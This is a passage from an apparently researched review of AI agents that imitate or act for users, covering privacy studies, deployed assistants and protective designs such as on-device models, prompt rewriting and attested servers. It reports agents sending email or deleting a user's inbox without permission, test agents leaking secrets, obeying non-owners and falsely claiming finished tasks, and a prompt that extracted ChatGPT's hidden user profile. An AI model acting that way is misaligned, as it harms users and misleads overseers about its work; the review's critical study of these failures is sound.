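Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to correct false conclusions and to keep some true ones from being passed on. They also wanted conclusions useful for only one task to expire when that task ended. Several wanted the company to ask before sharing anything with a third party, and one wanted to check a tool's actions, at least at first. All 12 of Fell's participants likewise at first preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission.

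People seem happier with automation when it cleans up information they have already shared. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy across many services, then showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine AI agents that might help. The three favourites all dealt with information already shared, and all would automate some or all of the work. The top choice, a "digital identity manager", had an 80% chance of being preferred to the least popular idea. Another favourite would periodically check in with users and adjust what they had shared to suit their current wishes.

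Participants trusted an AI to do this more accurately than they would themselves, which is understandable when someone has thousands of old posts. However, they were judging drawings, and every option was an AI agent. Such an agent would need access to all of a person's accounts, so it would create another place where their private information is collected.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people feel about limits on what an agent can read. The researchers asked 450 Americans for real personal information, including things they did not want their colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each participant in a group chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. Some agents could use all of the information, others could use only what the participant had not marked as private,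 and the rest could use none of it.

Among people who approved each message before the agent sent it, withholding the private items lowered privacy concern by 1.39 points compared with full access, and raised trust by 0.88 and willingness to use the agent by 1.10. Giving the agent no personal data lowered concern more, by 2.07 points, but raised willingness to use it by 0.97, no more than withholding only the private items did. So people responded well to limits they had set themselves, and little of the benefit depended on withholding everything. People gave these answers in a survey after a study of about 15 minutes, in which no real colleague could learn their private information.

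### What people say and what they do

People who say they care about privacy often use services that collect a lot of information about them. Half of Monteiro and colleagues' participants scored high on a standard measure of privacy concern, yet their comfort with the AI company using conclusions about them averaged 3.6, close to the 3.8 for the whole group. They all already used ChatGPT regularly, and one said that help with writing emails mattered more than the intrusion on personal boundaries.

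People who keep typing may still be sincere in their concern. The same study found that people objected most to conclusions they had not expected, and continuing to type doesn't mean accepting a risk they don't know about. Their behaviour shows that they wanted help with an email, not that they agreed to a profile of their loneliness, let alone to an agent that might mention it to a friend.

Concerns stated in an interview are also weak evidence, because people give up nothing by objecting. A stronger study would give people a working agent built from their own archive and record what they delete, which correspondents they exclude, and whether they still read its drafts after the first month. None of these studies did that. The friends in Liu and colleagues' study had five minutes with a clone, and the people in the counselling experiment had about ten, with a second session for some. That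 is too short for a user to become dependent on a clone, start copying it, or find out how a friendship changes after the agent sends something embarrassing.

The choice of participants probably makes the results more favourable than they would be in the general population. People who would never upload their chat history could not take part in the Reflective Layer study, and 15 of its 18 participants used language models every day. The counselling experiment excluded strong opponents. Larger samples recruited in the same way would give more precise averages for willing people but would still leave out those who refuse.

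These studies almost entirely leave out the people who corresponded with the user. The 18 friends in *Social Media Clones* come closest, but the users had invited them, and the interviews focused on how the clones behaved. No researcher showed correspondents, such as a sister or a former partner, their own old messages inside someone else's agent and asked whether they minded.

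## What deployed services have done with personal data

Companies already sell software that can read the archives an imitation agent would need. Most of these products are personalised assistants, but their record is relevant because an imitation agent would read the same messages under much the same terms. The evidence comes from company policies, press reports and user complaints. A complaint can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is, because few people post about an assistant that caused no problems.

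### ChatGPT and other people's texts

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search the user's Apple Messages, summarise group chats, draft replies and send them. OpenAI's suggested uses include offering a friend some free evenings for dinner and finding birthdays to add to the calendar (MacRumors, 2026).

To install the ChatGPT plugin that searches text messages, the user has to grant Full Disk Access, which gives access to much more of the computer than its messages. As Sataua reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't build an index of the messages, reads them only when a request calls for it, and stores the resulting chats on the user's computer by default.

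Local storage protects less than it may seem to. ChatGPT's models normally run on OpenAI's servers, so a conversation presumably has to go there to be summarised, even if the only lasting copy is on the Mac. Users can also store their chats in the cloud, where any texts in them may stay until the user deletes them and may inform ChatGPT's memory of the user. Suppose Lena's brother asks ChatGPT to catch him up on his sister before a family dinner, and the summary mentions that she has stopped drinking. If he keeps that chat in the cloud, her secret is stored on OpenAI's servers, although she never wrote to the company, and ChatGPT could mention it again when he asks about something else.

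Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, objects that nobody tells people in Lena's position that ChatGPT can read what they send, and that they can't refuse. He compares the plugin to spyware and warns that copies of messages in the cloud could become a "side door" for hackers or governments who can't break Apple's encryption. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout finds "spyware" a little too strong, because the Mac's owner has to switch the plugin on, but agrees that it brings "significant risk". Sataua reports no case of anyone obtaining messages from the cloud copies.

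The plugin can search a relationship's entire written record, whereas a screenshot shares one message that somebody chose. Esti Peshin draws this distinction in The Jerusalem Post's *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, in reply to the point that people have always been able to screenshot a text or paste it into a chatbot. The difference seems real, because Lena's brother would have to remember her secret and decide to share it by screenshot, but could share it through the plugin after forgetting that she told him.

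ChatGPT asks for approval before it sends a message, unless the user has given it standing permission. OpenAI advises care before granting that permission. OpenAI also acknowledges that certain tasks can disable the approval prompt, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*. ChatGPT may therefore send messages without approval even if the user never gave standing permission.

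Users can reduce the risk by leaving approval on, keeping chats off the cloud and asking about one conversation at a time. Correspondents have no such settings and can do little more than avoid text messages for highly sensitive matters, as the law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers to do.

### Gmail and Gemini

In November 2025, the security company Malwarebytes claimed that Google was using Gmail messages to train its Gemini models. Google denied this, and Malwarebytes withdrew the claim after concluding that it had misunderstood Gmail's "smart features" (VICE, *Google Says Gmail Doesn’t Use Your Emails to Train Its AI*, 2025).

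Google's position is that Gemini does not learn directly from a user's inbox, according to Hively (2026) in *Gemini could be poking through your emails*. This may reassure users who connect Gmail to Gemini more than it should, because Gemini can still learn indirectly. *Connecting Google Gemini to Google Workspace* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) analyzes Google's terms as they stood in late September. According to that analysis, Google does not train on a personal user's inbox as such, but it may train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from the inbox when it answers a request. Human reviewers may read some of them. For a short email, there may be little difference between the summary and the original, and Google warns that the summary "may just be the email or file".

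Claude wrote that analysis, which is a reason for some caution about its details. Jackson (2026), in *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail*, gives the same retention periods for Gemini chats. Jackson also reports that Gmail's smart features are on by default in the United States but off in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland. To turn them off, an American has to change settings in Gmail, in Google Workspace and again in the phone app, and loses Google's writing suggestions.

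Google promises customers with a qualifying business account that it won't have people review their content, or use it to train models outside their organisation, without permission. The same email from Lena would therefore have more protection in her brother's work account than in his personal one, even though it is just as private in both. For personal accounts, Google relies on legitimate interest to process information about other people in emails, so it does not ask for those people's consent.

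### Emails kept after disconnection

Instinct is an invitation-only assistant that connects to a user's accounts and acts for them. Bhatia (2026) used it for a month to manage email and track flights, and found it extremely good but worried about privacy (*I've been using an AI agent for a month*).

In August 2026, Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later it sent her a summary of her emails. She found that the connection was off, but Instinct had kept its own searchable copies of her emails, the last dating from before she disconnected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) therefore records the case as use of retained data, not as evidence that Instinct still had access to her Gmail.

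Instinct's terms allowed this, at least by early September. According to Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?*, which also promotes Norton's rival assistant, the terms stated that after a disconnection "we may still use the indexed Connected Service Input data" unless the user follows the instructions for requesting deletion. Vo could have requested deletion too, if she had known it was a separate step. Most people would probably expect an assistant to stop summarising their email once they had disconnected it, and asking them at that point whether they also wanted their data deleted would have cleared this up.

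The company's chief executive, Noah Shinn, responded in general terms, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that his team was working to address users' cybersecurity concerns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026).

Critics also objected that Instinct could train its models on user data. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which the company revised five days after Vo's complaint, bars training on data from Google Workspace, including Gmail, so Vo's emails should have been excluded under this policy. It allows training on much of the other user data, which may include private messages from other connected services, unless the user opts out.

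In each of these services, switching something off mostly affects what happens next. Data the service already holds may remain.

| What the user does | What it stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects Google from Instinct | New emails reaching Instinct | Copies it has already indexed |
| Opts out of training at Instinct | Training on most of their later data | Models already trained on earlier data; training on anything flagged for safety review |
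| Disconnects Gmail from Gemini | New searches of the inbox | Excerpts in earlier Gemini chats |
| Turns off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting | Long-term storage of most new chats | New chats for 72 hours; chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years |
| Removes ChatGPT's Messages plugin | New searches of texts | Texts in chats stored in the cloud, and any memories based on them |

An imitation agent built on retrieval would have the same problem. After the user revoked its access to their accounts, it could still use everything in its index to answer the user's friends.

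### What chatbots remember

Chatbots also build up records of their users without access to their inboxes. ChatGPT saves short notes, called memories, which users can read, change and delete. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. But Dash and colleagues examined records that users donated and found that 35 of the 65 people with saved memories had at least one entry in the GDPR's specially protected categories.

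The researchers counted 151 sensitive entries, but they detected a request to save or forget something in only 84 of all 2,050 entries. So at least 67 of the sensitive entries had no detected request behind them, though both counts are rough. Users could have deleted these entries, but they would first have had to look for notes they had probably never asked for.

ChatGPT has also drawn on a longer profile compiled from past chats. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, June 2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who got ChatGPT to print his. The profile recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, was particularly fond of pelicans, often double-checked facts and had experimented with prickly pear syrup. It also listed his phone model and average message length, and rated nine of his last 121 messages as "bad interaction quality".

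Willison obtained the profile with a prompt that named its internal headings. Within weeks, readers of Schneier's blog reported that ChatGPT refused the same request. One reader who had tried the prompt earlier found that the profile gave the wrong date for several conversations, one of them off by a year. He then asked what the profile implied about his personality and received scores on five traits. A user could turn off the setting that let ChatGPT refer to past chats, but that is excessive for someone who only wants to correct a date.

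OpenAI may have changed the feature since then, but Willison's profile looks much like the ones builders write for an imitation agent. It already summarises his interests, habits and manner of speaking. A provider that holds such profiles could start imitating its customers without asking them for anything new. The imitations might not be very good, since people don't write to a chatbot the way they write to their friends.

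### Assistants that act without asking

Google and OpenAI both expect assistants to do more without approval. Google's Blake Barnes told Fortune (2026) that Gmail might move toward this in stages. Users now decide whether to send each suggested reply. Later, Gmail would suggest actions for them to approve, and eventually they could tell it to answer certain kinds of email automatically. OpenAI already lets eligible ChatGPT users set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives.

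Some users say their assistants have acted without permission. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported in August 2026 that the assistant Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. Her report is the only evidence of the incident. The AI Incident Database describes the email as innocuous, but Stanton said the incident broke her trust, and she disconnected her email.

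Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had a more damaging experience with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. It had worked on a small "toy" inbox before she gave it her real one. The real inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the task, a process called compaction. According to Yue, compaction lost her original instruction, and the agent began deleting her emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find.

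Yue had taken more precautions than most users would. Her test failed to predict what happened because the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The leakage experiments also used small, invented archives, so they could mislead in the same way. An agent that keeps a user's secret when it has 30 stored facts might lose the instruction to do so when it has to condense ten years of messages.

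*Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases in which something went wrong during tests of agents that could use tools and communicate with several people. Agents disclosed sensitive information and followed orders from people who did not own them. In several cases, they reported finishing a task when they had not.

These were realistic tests of agents, not observations of products in ordinary use. The researchers also mention some failed attempts, but eleven selected cases can't give a failure rate. No study seems to have measured how often agents that already talk to the public expose private facts about their owners. This would be difficult to measure because only the owner knows which of the agent's statements are both true and private.

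### Executives, coaches and professors with AI doubles

Most imitation agents already in regular use copy well-known or senior people, who offer them openly. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes several. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the cryptocurrency company Circle, used Claude to build a writing assistant that imitates how he thinks and writes. He liked the results so much that he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try out ideas on it before bringing them to him.

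Some people use start-ups such as Delphi, which turns a customer's content and instructions into a chatbot with their voice. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, has a double that holds about 100 conversations a day. The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers people to hers when they can't afford her fee. Greg Buzek, a retail analyst, charges $30 a month for a chatbot that discusses some of his firm's research. Harvard Business School lets students in an online course practise their pitches on video doubles of its professors.

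These people supplied very different material from the archive in *Who are you?* Adam Dorrell, a software executive, trained his double on about two million words of his content, and the Harvard doubles draw on the professors' expertise and the school's research. A double built from books and podcasts has few secrets to leak and needs little text written by correspondents. Allaire's double is an exception because he also used internal communications. If those included messages from staff, his double might repeat to one employee what another had told him in confidence. He could have avoided this risk by using only his public writing, though the double might then have less information about how he runs the company.

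The people who talk to a double may risk more than its owner does. At 100 conversations a day, Rachitsky's double has about 36,500 a year, many of them presumably with people describing their business plans. Allaire's employees are in a more delicate position when they talk to his double, because if he can read the conversations, they are in effect sending him any half-formed complaint they try out on it.

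Some people would not accept a double in place of the real person. Lou Shipley, a former chief executive who teaches more than 500 Harvard students a year, tried having his double meet students for him. He said it went badly because "they actually want to meet me". Dorrell had a similar experience, although his double had seemed "like magic" to him.

The doubles seem to do best when the alternative is no contact at all. Someone who can't afford Cohn loses nothing by talking to a bot, and most of Circle's employees would never get an hour with Allaire. Shipley's students, however, had some claim on his time, and a double looked like a way of withholding it. This pattern fits Danaher and Nyholm's condition that the situation must not call for the real person. But the evidence is a handful of stories, mostly told by owners who have reason to like their doubles. Buzek sells access to his, and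 Rachitsky has become an adviser to Delphi.

### Copies of employees

Employees at the storage company Wasabi have begun making video doubles of their colleagues. The first came about when Sean Greenhalgh, who manages digital content, needed a video of the head of sales, who was in Switzerland. Greenhalgh made an artificial one and, as a joke, put the executive on a horse in a cowboy costume. A marketing executive later used her own double to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese. These videos copy a person's appearance but use scripted words, so they are not full imitation agents. If the marketing executive doesn't speak Japanese, she had to trust someone else to check what she appeared to say.

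Sensay, an early start-up, plans to help companies keep the knowledge of departing employees by making AI versions of them that stay on as a kind of consultant. The plan does not show that any employer has copied its staff without their agreement. But the incentives differ from those behind Allaire's double, since Allaire chose what went into it and can shut it down. An employer would probably hold the work records, and a former employee might not learn that the copy had given bad advice under their name.

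Such a copy would also break Branwen's rule that nobody should use an agent to replace its user. BuddyPro, which makes doubles for experts, appeals to their fear of replacement in its advertising, telling them to "make sure it's YOUR AI doing the replacing". A well-known consultant can follow that advice, but an employee whose emails belong to the company would have to negotiate with it before leaving. Even a copy made with the employee's agreement would contain years of messages from colleagues who had no part in the negotiation.

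## Designs that keep the data under the user's control

Most deployed services process a user's messages on a company's servers, on terms the company can change. Engineers have proposed ways to send the company less, or to stop it from reading what it receives. Different designs apply to the stored archive, the text that leaves the user's device, the computer that runs the model, and the permission to use a message at all.

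Suppose Joel texts his friend Marta that he has lymphoma, that he starts chemotherapy at St Anne's Hospital on the 14th, and that nobody at work knows. Marta has an ordinary imitation agent, which keeps her archive with a cloud provider and retrieves old messages whenever somebody writes to her. The provider's computers can now read Joel's text, both in the index of her archive and in any prompt that includes it. The provider's staff could read it too if company policy allowed, and an intruder or a court could obtain it.

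### Storage the user owns

A personal data store keeps the archive somewhere the user controls, and other services must request parts of it. In *Puda*, Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026) built one for web browsing. A browser extension records the address, title and content of every page the user visits. Other software, meant to run on the user's own device or private server, turns the record into three versions. The most detailed version lists each page with a summary. Another contains only keywords. The most private contains only categories from a fixed list, which has 26 broad categories divided into 256 narrower ones and then 810 narrower still. The user chooses which version a service receives.

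Restricting the software's output to a fixed list of entries gives a firmer guarantee of privacy than telling a model to leave out private details, because a model that writes a summary may still include a name that is not on the list, such as "St Anne's".

Maeda and colleagues tested Puda with a travel planner. Eight people in Japan played 20 invented characters, such as an 18-year-old K-pop fan, and browsed as each character would. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then planned trips for the characters using different amounts of data. The same model graded each plan out of five for how well it matched the character's tastes, how fresh the suggestions were and how sound the reasons were.

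If Marta read Joel's text on a messaging website, the extension would record it with the rest of the page. The middle column below shows what the planner might then receive.

| What Marta shares | What the planner might learn from Joel's text | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 2.28 |
| Name, birth date, gender and address | Nothing | 3.30 |
| The same, plus the narrowest categories | An interest in a health condition | 4.20 |
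| The same, plus the best set of keywords | "Lymphoma", "St Anne's" | 4.27 |
| The same, plus the detailed history | A summary of the text | 4.32 |

The categories achieved 97.2% of the detailed history's score. That figure slightly overstates their benefit, because a planner with no data achieved 53%. The categories provided about 88% of the detailed history's improvement over the basic profile. The model's grades agreed only moderately with those of eight human raters.

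Two features of the test weakened the privacy it offered. Every version that shared any data included the character's name and address. And a cloud model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, chose the categories after reading the detailed history, because the history was too long for many models that run on a user's own device. OpenAI would therefore have received a summary of Joel's text even if the travel planner learned only of an interest in health. Maeda and colleagues treat the cloud model as a stand-in for better local models in the future. They also designed a system for granting and checking permissions but did not build it.

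Categories don't show whether an illness is Marta's or Joel's, so a travel planner might conclude that Marta has cancer. They would also be nearly useless for imitation, since nobody could learn to write like Marta from a list of her interests. Puda looks more useful as a filter between her agent and the services it deals with. The agent would keep her full archive, and a hotel website would get only the categories.

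*Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Li, Van den Burg and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to news and book recommendations. Software on the user's side writes a plain-language list of interests, which the user can read and edit. The news site or bookseller receives only embeddings of those interests and looks for items with similar embeddings. This method outperformed several strong existing methods on two standard datasets. The embeddings hide the wording of the interests but may still reveal their subject. If Marta's list included "living with lymphoma", the news site could see that her profile matched its articles about cancer.

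### Rewriting a question before it leaves

Another design lets a small model on the user's device query a stronger remote model without sending it everything the user typed. In *Controlling What You Share* (Ramírez, Birch and Titov, 2025), the user writes a "privacy profile", a plain instruction about what to hide. Marta might write, "Never mention other people's health."

She then asks for help with a message offering Joel lifts to chemotherapy. The local model rewrites her request, perhaps as a message to "a friend who needs help with transport", and checks the new version against her instruction. If the new version passes, the outside model answers it, and the local model uses that answer to write the message with Joel's details restored. Otherwise, the local model writes the message itself and sends nothing to the outside model.

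Ramírez and colleagues tested this on 15,282 real requests that people had typed into chatbots, all containing personal information. They generated a privacy profile for each request, mostly by deciding at random which details to protect. They then measured how many of the protected details appeared in the rewritten requests, openly or by implication. They also had a model judge whether the final answer was at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the original request.

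| Method | Answer at least as good | Protected details that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B answers alone on the user's device | 44% | None |
| Microsoft's Presidio replaces names and similar details | 51% | 39% |
| Llama 8B rewrites the request | 53% | 8% |
| Llama 8B rewrites it after fine-tuning for the task | 68% | 6% |
| Llama 70B rewrites it | 67% | 12% |

The fine-tuned model withheld 94% of the details the user wanted protected. It never leaked an email address or credit card number, but it leaked 7% of the details about health and 12% of those about religion. Context reveals such details; an email offering a refund, for instance, implies that its writer sells something.

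In the paper's own showcase, a man asks for help with a short description of himself and tells the software to hide, among other things, that he likes the outdoors. The rewritten request leaks this detail by saying that he enjoys spending time outdoors.

A 7% failure rate is much better than sending everything, but the risk grows with each request. If Marta's agent made ten requests involving Joel's illness, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one would reveal the illness would be about 52%. Ramírez and colleagues did not test longer conversations, in which several harmless versions might together reveal what each one hides.

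Rewriting a prompt to remove secrets works better for a single question than for an imitation agent. The system in *Who are you?* needed old messages in its prompt as samples of style, and paraphrasing them would remove the style along with the secrets. Instead, the outside model could suggest what to say, and a local model could put it in Marta's words.

### Running the whole agent on the user's device

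The surest way to keep Joel's text from a provider is not to send it. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that future imitation agents might run entirely on the user's device and update themselves from new messages. Some products already work partly this way. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Your files stay put* that Perplexity's agent can now begin a task in the cloud and hand the confidential parts to a model on the user's Mac. This handoff protects Joel only if the system recognises his text as confidential.

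Local models are well suited to imitation because it doesn't seem to require a very large model. Shi and colleagues' most convincing copies used Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good laptop. A small model that imitates its user convincingly may still give poor advice or make bad decisions.

Older computers are another obstacle. The company sol pbc makes a journal app that uses a model to organise what its users write. In *confidential processing*, company writers jer and extro (2026) say that their main goal is to run everything locally, but that some people's computers are too old to run even their small model. They therefore offer the same model in the cloud as a paid option.

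With a fully local agent, the provider couldn't read Joel's text. Marta's partner could still read it on her unlocked laptop, and so could a thief who knew her password. Another program with access to the whole disk, such as ChatGPT's Messages plugin, might also be able to read the agent's files. Marta would be responsible for updates and backups, and anyone who obtained an unencrypted backup could read the text there.

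### Rented servers that their operator cannot read

Services usually encrypt data on disk and as it crosses a network. But Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that this protection ends when a model processes the prompt, because the text is then unencrypted in memory, where whoever operates the computer could read it.

A trusted execution environment is meant to close that gap. It is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory off limits to the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. The user's device also needs evidence that it has reached such a processor, and not an ordinary server posing as one. Checking this evidence is called attestation. In sol pbc's service, the journal app does it before sending any text or login details:

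1. The app asks the server for signed evidence about its hardware and software.
2. It checks that AMD signed the processor's report and Nvidia's keys support the evidence from the graphics chip. It also checks a fresh record of the software with which the machine started.
3. It compares the results with values built into the app's open-source code, and rejects a processor whose firmware is too old.
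4. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

Because the expected values are inside the app, the company can't change what the app accepts without releasing a new version that everyone can inspect. This is the company's own account of its product, and jer and extro acknowledge gaps they are still working to close.

Attestation identifies the program on the server but doesn't show that the program is harmless. A genuine protected processor could run software that saves a copy of every prompt, so somebody has to read the code, and users who can't read it have to trust whoever does. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish the software behind its protected service so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. heise online's *Confer* reports that the source code is public for Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal. According to Freedom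 of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores, and people with the necessary skills can check the code on the server.

If all of this works, Joel's text reaches the server encrypted and only the protected program can read it. The provider's staff, or an intruder in the rest of its network, would find only scrambled data. A flaw in the processor could remove this protection for many users at once.

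Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, are not convinced that this hardware is enough to protect private messages. Services such as Signal rest on the assumption that only the participants can read a conversation, and they use mathematics to support it. Sending Joel's text to even a well-protected server adds a third place where a computer reads it, and its privacy there depends on chip makers he did not choose as well as on mathematics.

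Google wants such servers to keep data between requests. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a lasting memory in its protected cloud. According to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), this would give assistants continuity across a user's devices. Marta would not have to rebuild her agent when she bought a new phone, but a record of Joel's illness might stay in the cloud between requests. By contrast, sol pbc's app sends one piece of work at a time and leaves the rest of the journal on the user's device.

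### Branwen's case against keeping everything at home

Branwen argues in *Guardian Angels* that people should prefer protected rented servers to computers at home. He calls local models a "particularly dangerous" temptation. He thinks most people who defend them already like running their own machines, look for reasons afterwards, and assume that the user's time is worth nothing. He cites Marlinspike's remark that people don't want to run their own servers and never will.

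Branwen's practical objections are harder to dismiss. Relatives and burglars can get at a home computer. Houses have limited electricity and unreliable internet connections, and they can burn down. An agent that holds records of someone's whole life would also attract skilled attackers, and Branwen doubts that hobbyists could afford the full-time security staff needed to resist them.

Branwen agrees with supporters of local models that the ordinary cloud is unacceptable. In the United States, the third-party doctrine weakens legal protection for data that a company holds, while a home computer keeps at least some protection under the Fourth Amendment. He proposes a tamper-proof server that the user checks by attestation and can wipe and reload when an upgrade is due. The company can't readily hand over data it can't read. He hopes that privacy law will catch up once such agents are common.

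The case for a hosted agent depends on how much the agent does. Branwen's proposed agent would work around the clock, direct many other agents and keep training on its user. He estimates that continual training alone at least triples the running cost, and that three separately trained models would cost more than six times as much as one ordinary model. Few homes could supply that much computing power. An agent that only drafts Marta's replies needs far less, and a small local model seems better for that job because Joel's text never reaches a server. Branwen's argument is more persuasive for people who want a powerful agent and would never install security updates.

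### Removing names and conversations

A builder can also remove the most sensitive material before the agent uses the archive. Wellyanto and colleagues did this by hand and found no leaks of other people's information in their games. However, a team member also watched every session, ready to stop it if the system mentioned something like a friend's name, and an ordinary user would not have that safeguard.

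Changing Joel's name to "Person 412" does little to protect his privacy. The text still gives a disease, a hospital and a date, and the messages around it may mention his job and his children. Anyone who could read the text before still can, and someone who knows Joel would probably recognise him. Presidio's 39% leak rate shows the same weakness, because the tool mainly looks for names and other standard identifiers.

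Wellyanto and colleagues note that redacting names can also limit a system's ability to recall useful information. Suppose the builder of Marta's agent replaces names with codes and deletes the list linking the two. If Joel then writes to the agent under his own name, it has no direct way to find his earlier messages. Keeping the list on Marta's device would solve this problem, because software there could replace Joel's name with his code before sending a request and restore the name in the answer. But anyone who obtained the list could undo the redaction.

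Removing the whole conversation protects Joel much better. Nobody can get his text from the agent, though Marta's messages to other friends may still mention his illness. But the agent also loses that conversation's record of his illness, so when he cancels dinner on the 14th, it may tease him for always cancelling, in the same tone Marta used before she knew he was ill.

Some facts are therefore dangerous in replies to most people but necessary in replies to one person. Deleting them would remove them from every reply. Marta could instead keep Joel's conversation in a separate part of the archive and let the agent search it only when Joel writes.

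### Consent that can change

All of these designs let Marta decide what happens to Joel's text. But dynamic consent is meant to keep asking the person the data is about for permission. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) defines it as an ongoing process in which people choose what kinds of data to share and for what purposes, see how others use the data, change their choices and withdraw. The study asked people in Switzerland about donating data to a public-interest AI project and gave them a dashboard with such choices.

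*Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) reports that interest in the idea is also growing in medicine, because researchers increasingly reuse health records in ways the original consent did not cover. Brooke proposes dashboards for people whom researchers have cloned. The dashboards, which she has not tested, would also tell people when a study used their data and summarise what it found.

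In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) would require new consent whenever a model of a person is used for a new purpose. In one of their examples, a clinic simulates how a patient with depression might respond to different treatments. An insurer should not use the same model to judge the patient's risk without a new justification, a review and his agreement. They think the patient should have rights to inspect, correct, limit and retire the model, whoever holds the files, and that "ownership" is the wrong word for these rights.

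With dynamic consent, Joel might let Marta's agent use his text to draft her replies to him, but forbid it to use the text with anyone else or for training. He could withdraw that permission after his treatment. A permission is only an instruction to the software and doesn't encrypt the text, so the number of people who could still read it would depend on where the agent runs.

Withdrawing consent gets harder once the agent has passed the text on. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that another agent may keep acting as if the user still consented, and that other recipients may already have stored the data. One request can also lead to many smaller ones. If Marta's agent can't book Joel a taxi with one company, it may try two more and give each of them the hospital's name.

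Managing permissions could also take considerable work. If Joel has written to 300 people over the past ten years, and one in ten of them builds an agent, he has 30 sets of permissions to manage during chemotherapy. A single default for all his conversations would be easier on him, but it would need to be stored somewhere that every agent checks.

### Controls inside the messaging platform

The messaging platform is the obvious place to give the other person in a conversation some control, since it already connects both people. Wellyanto and colleagues propose that platforms notify that person when someone connects the conversation to an AI assistant, honour a refusal for that conversation, and let the person cut off access later.

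Joel would get a notice that Marta wanted to connect their chat to her agent. If he refused, the platform would withhold the chat from the agent, and only he, Marta and anyone with access to their devices could read his messages. If he agreed and later changed his mind, the platform could stop supplying the messages, but it couldn't retrieve copies the agent had already made.

Notices can harm the user. A woman who uses an AI system to organise years of threatening messages from a former partner would not want the platform to tell him, let alone allow him to refuse. Any workable scheme would need exceptions, and limiting them to people like her would be hard.

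These controls work only if the agent has to request the messages from the platform, and usually it doesn't. Joel's app encrypts his text before sending it, and Marta's device decrypts it so that she can read it. Her Mac then keeps a copy in an ordinary database. A program with permission to read her disk can copy the text from there without contacting the platform, so the platform has no request to refuse or access to revoke, and it may never learn that the text was copied. ChatGPT's Messages plugin reads such a local copy. In Wellyanto and colleagues' paper, the lead author collected his own iMessages the same way.

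A platform could make this harder by encrypting the copy on Marta's computer and giving the key only to approved programs. Apple is well placed to do this because it makes both Messages and the Mac's operating system. But Marta could still take screenshots or type out the text, and European law entitles her to a copy of much of her data. The encryption would also interfere with independent backup programs. It might be more realistic to attach Joel's refusal to the stored message and require AI providers to respect it. Such a requirement would bind established companies, but not someone running her own software at home.

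### When an authorised agent discloses too much

Suppose Marta adopts the best of these designs. She keeps her archive on her own device, her agent uses a protected server that passes every check, and Joel has agreed that the agent may use his text to help Marta help him. Then a colleague of theirs writes to ask whether Joel could present a project on the 14th. The agent finds the text and replies, "I'd pick another day, and maybe keep his next few weeks light."

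The colleague now has good reason to suspect that Joel is ill, even though no intruder broke in and no provider read anything. Encryption keeps Joel's text from people who don't have the key, but the agent must be able to read the text to use it, and it sent the hint to a recipient it was allowed to write to. Huang and colleagues found that even models told to protect privacy often leave such clues in their replies, and changing where the archive is stored does not prevent this.

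Joel's consent doesn't prevent it either. He agreed to a purpose, and the agent's reply arguably served that purpose by sparing him a presentation on the day of his treatment. A stricter permission would have helped only if the software had correctly applied it to a question that didn't mention his health.

Strong encryption can even make this kind of mistake harder to catch. A provider that can't read Marta's messages can't notice that her agent has started revealing secrets, or that someone has stolen the agent and is using it to ask her relatives for money. Checks would have to run on her own device or inside the protected server, and she would have to review the results herself. A limit on what the agent may say to each person could have stopped the hint, as could letting Marta read the reply first.

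## Designs that keep the user in charge of what the agent says and does

Marta could have stopped the hint about Joel by reading her agent's reply before it went out. Many designs for keeping a user in charge rely on this kind of review, so they depend on how carefully people read what an agent shows them.

Suppose Ruth gets a job offer by email on Thursday and has until noon on Friday to answer. Her agent has two years of messages in which she complains about her manager, so it predicts that she would accept. It drafts "Delighted to accept!" in her usual style and attaches a summary of her career. But her manager resigned that morning, and the agent has no record of it because Ruth heard the news in person. The summary also includes her current salary, which she once told the agent never to share with recruiters.

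Ruth needs control over what the agent does and over the stored facts, guesses and habits it uses to predict her. Even if that information were perfect, the agent would still need her permission to accept a job for her.

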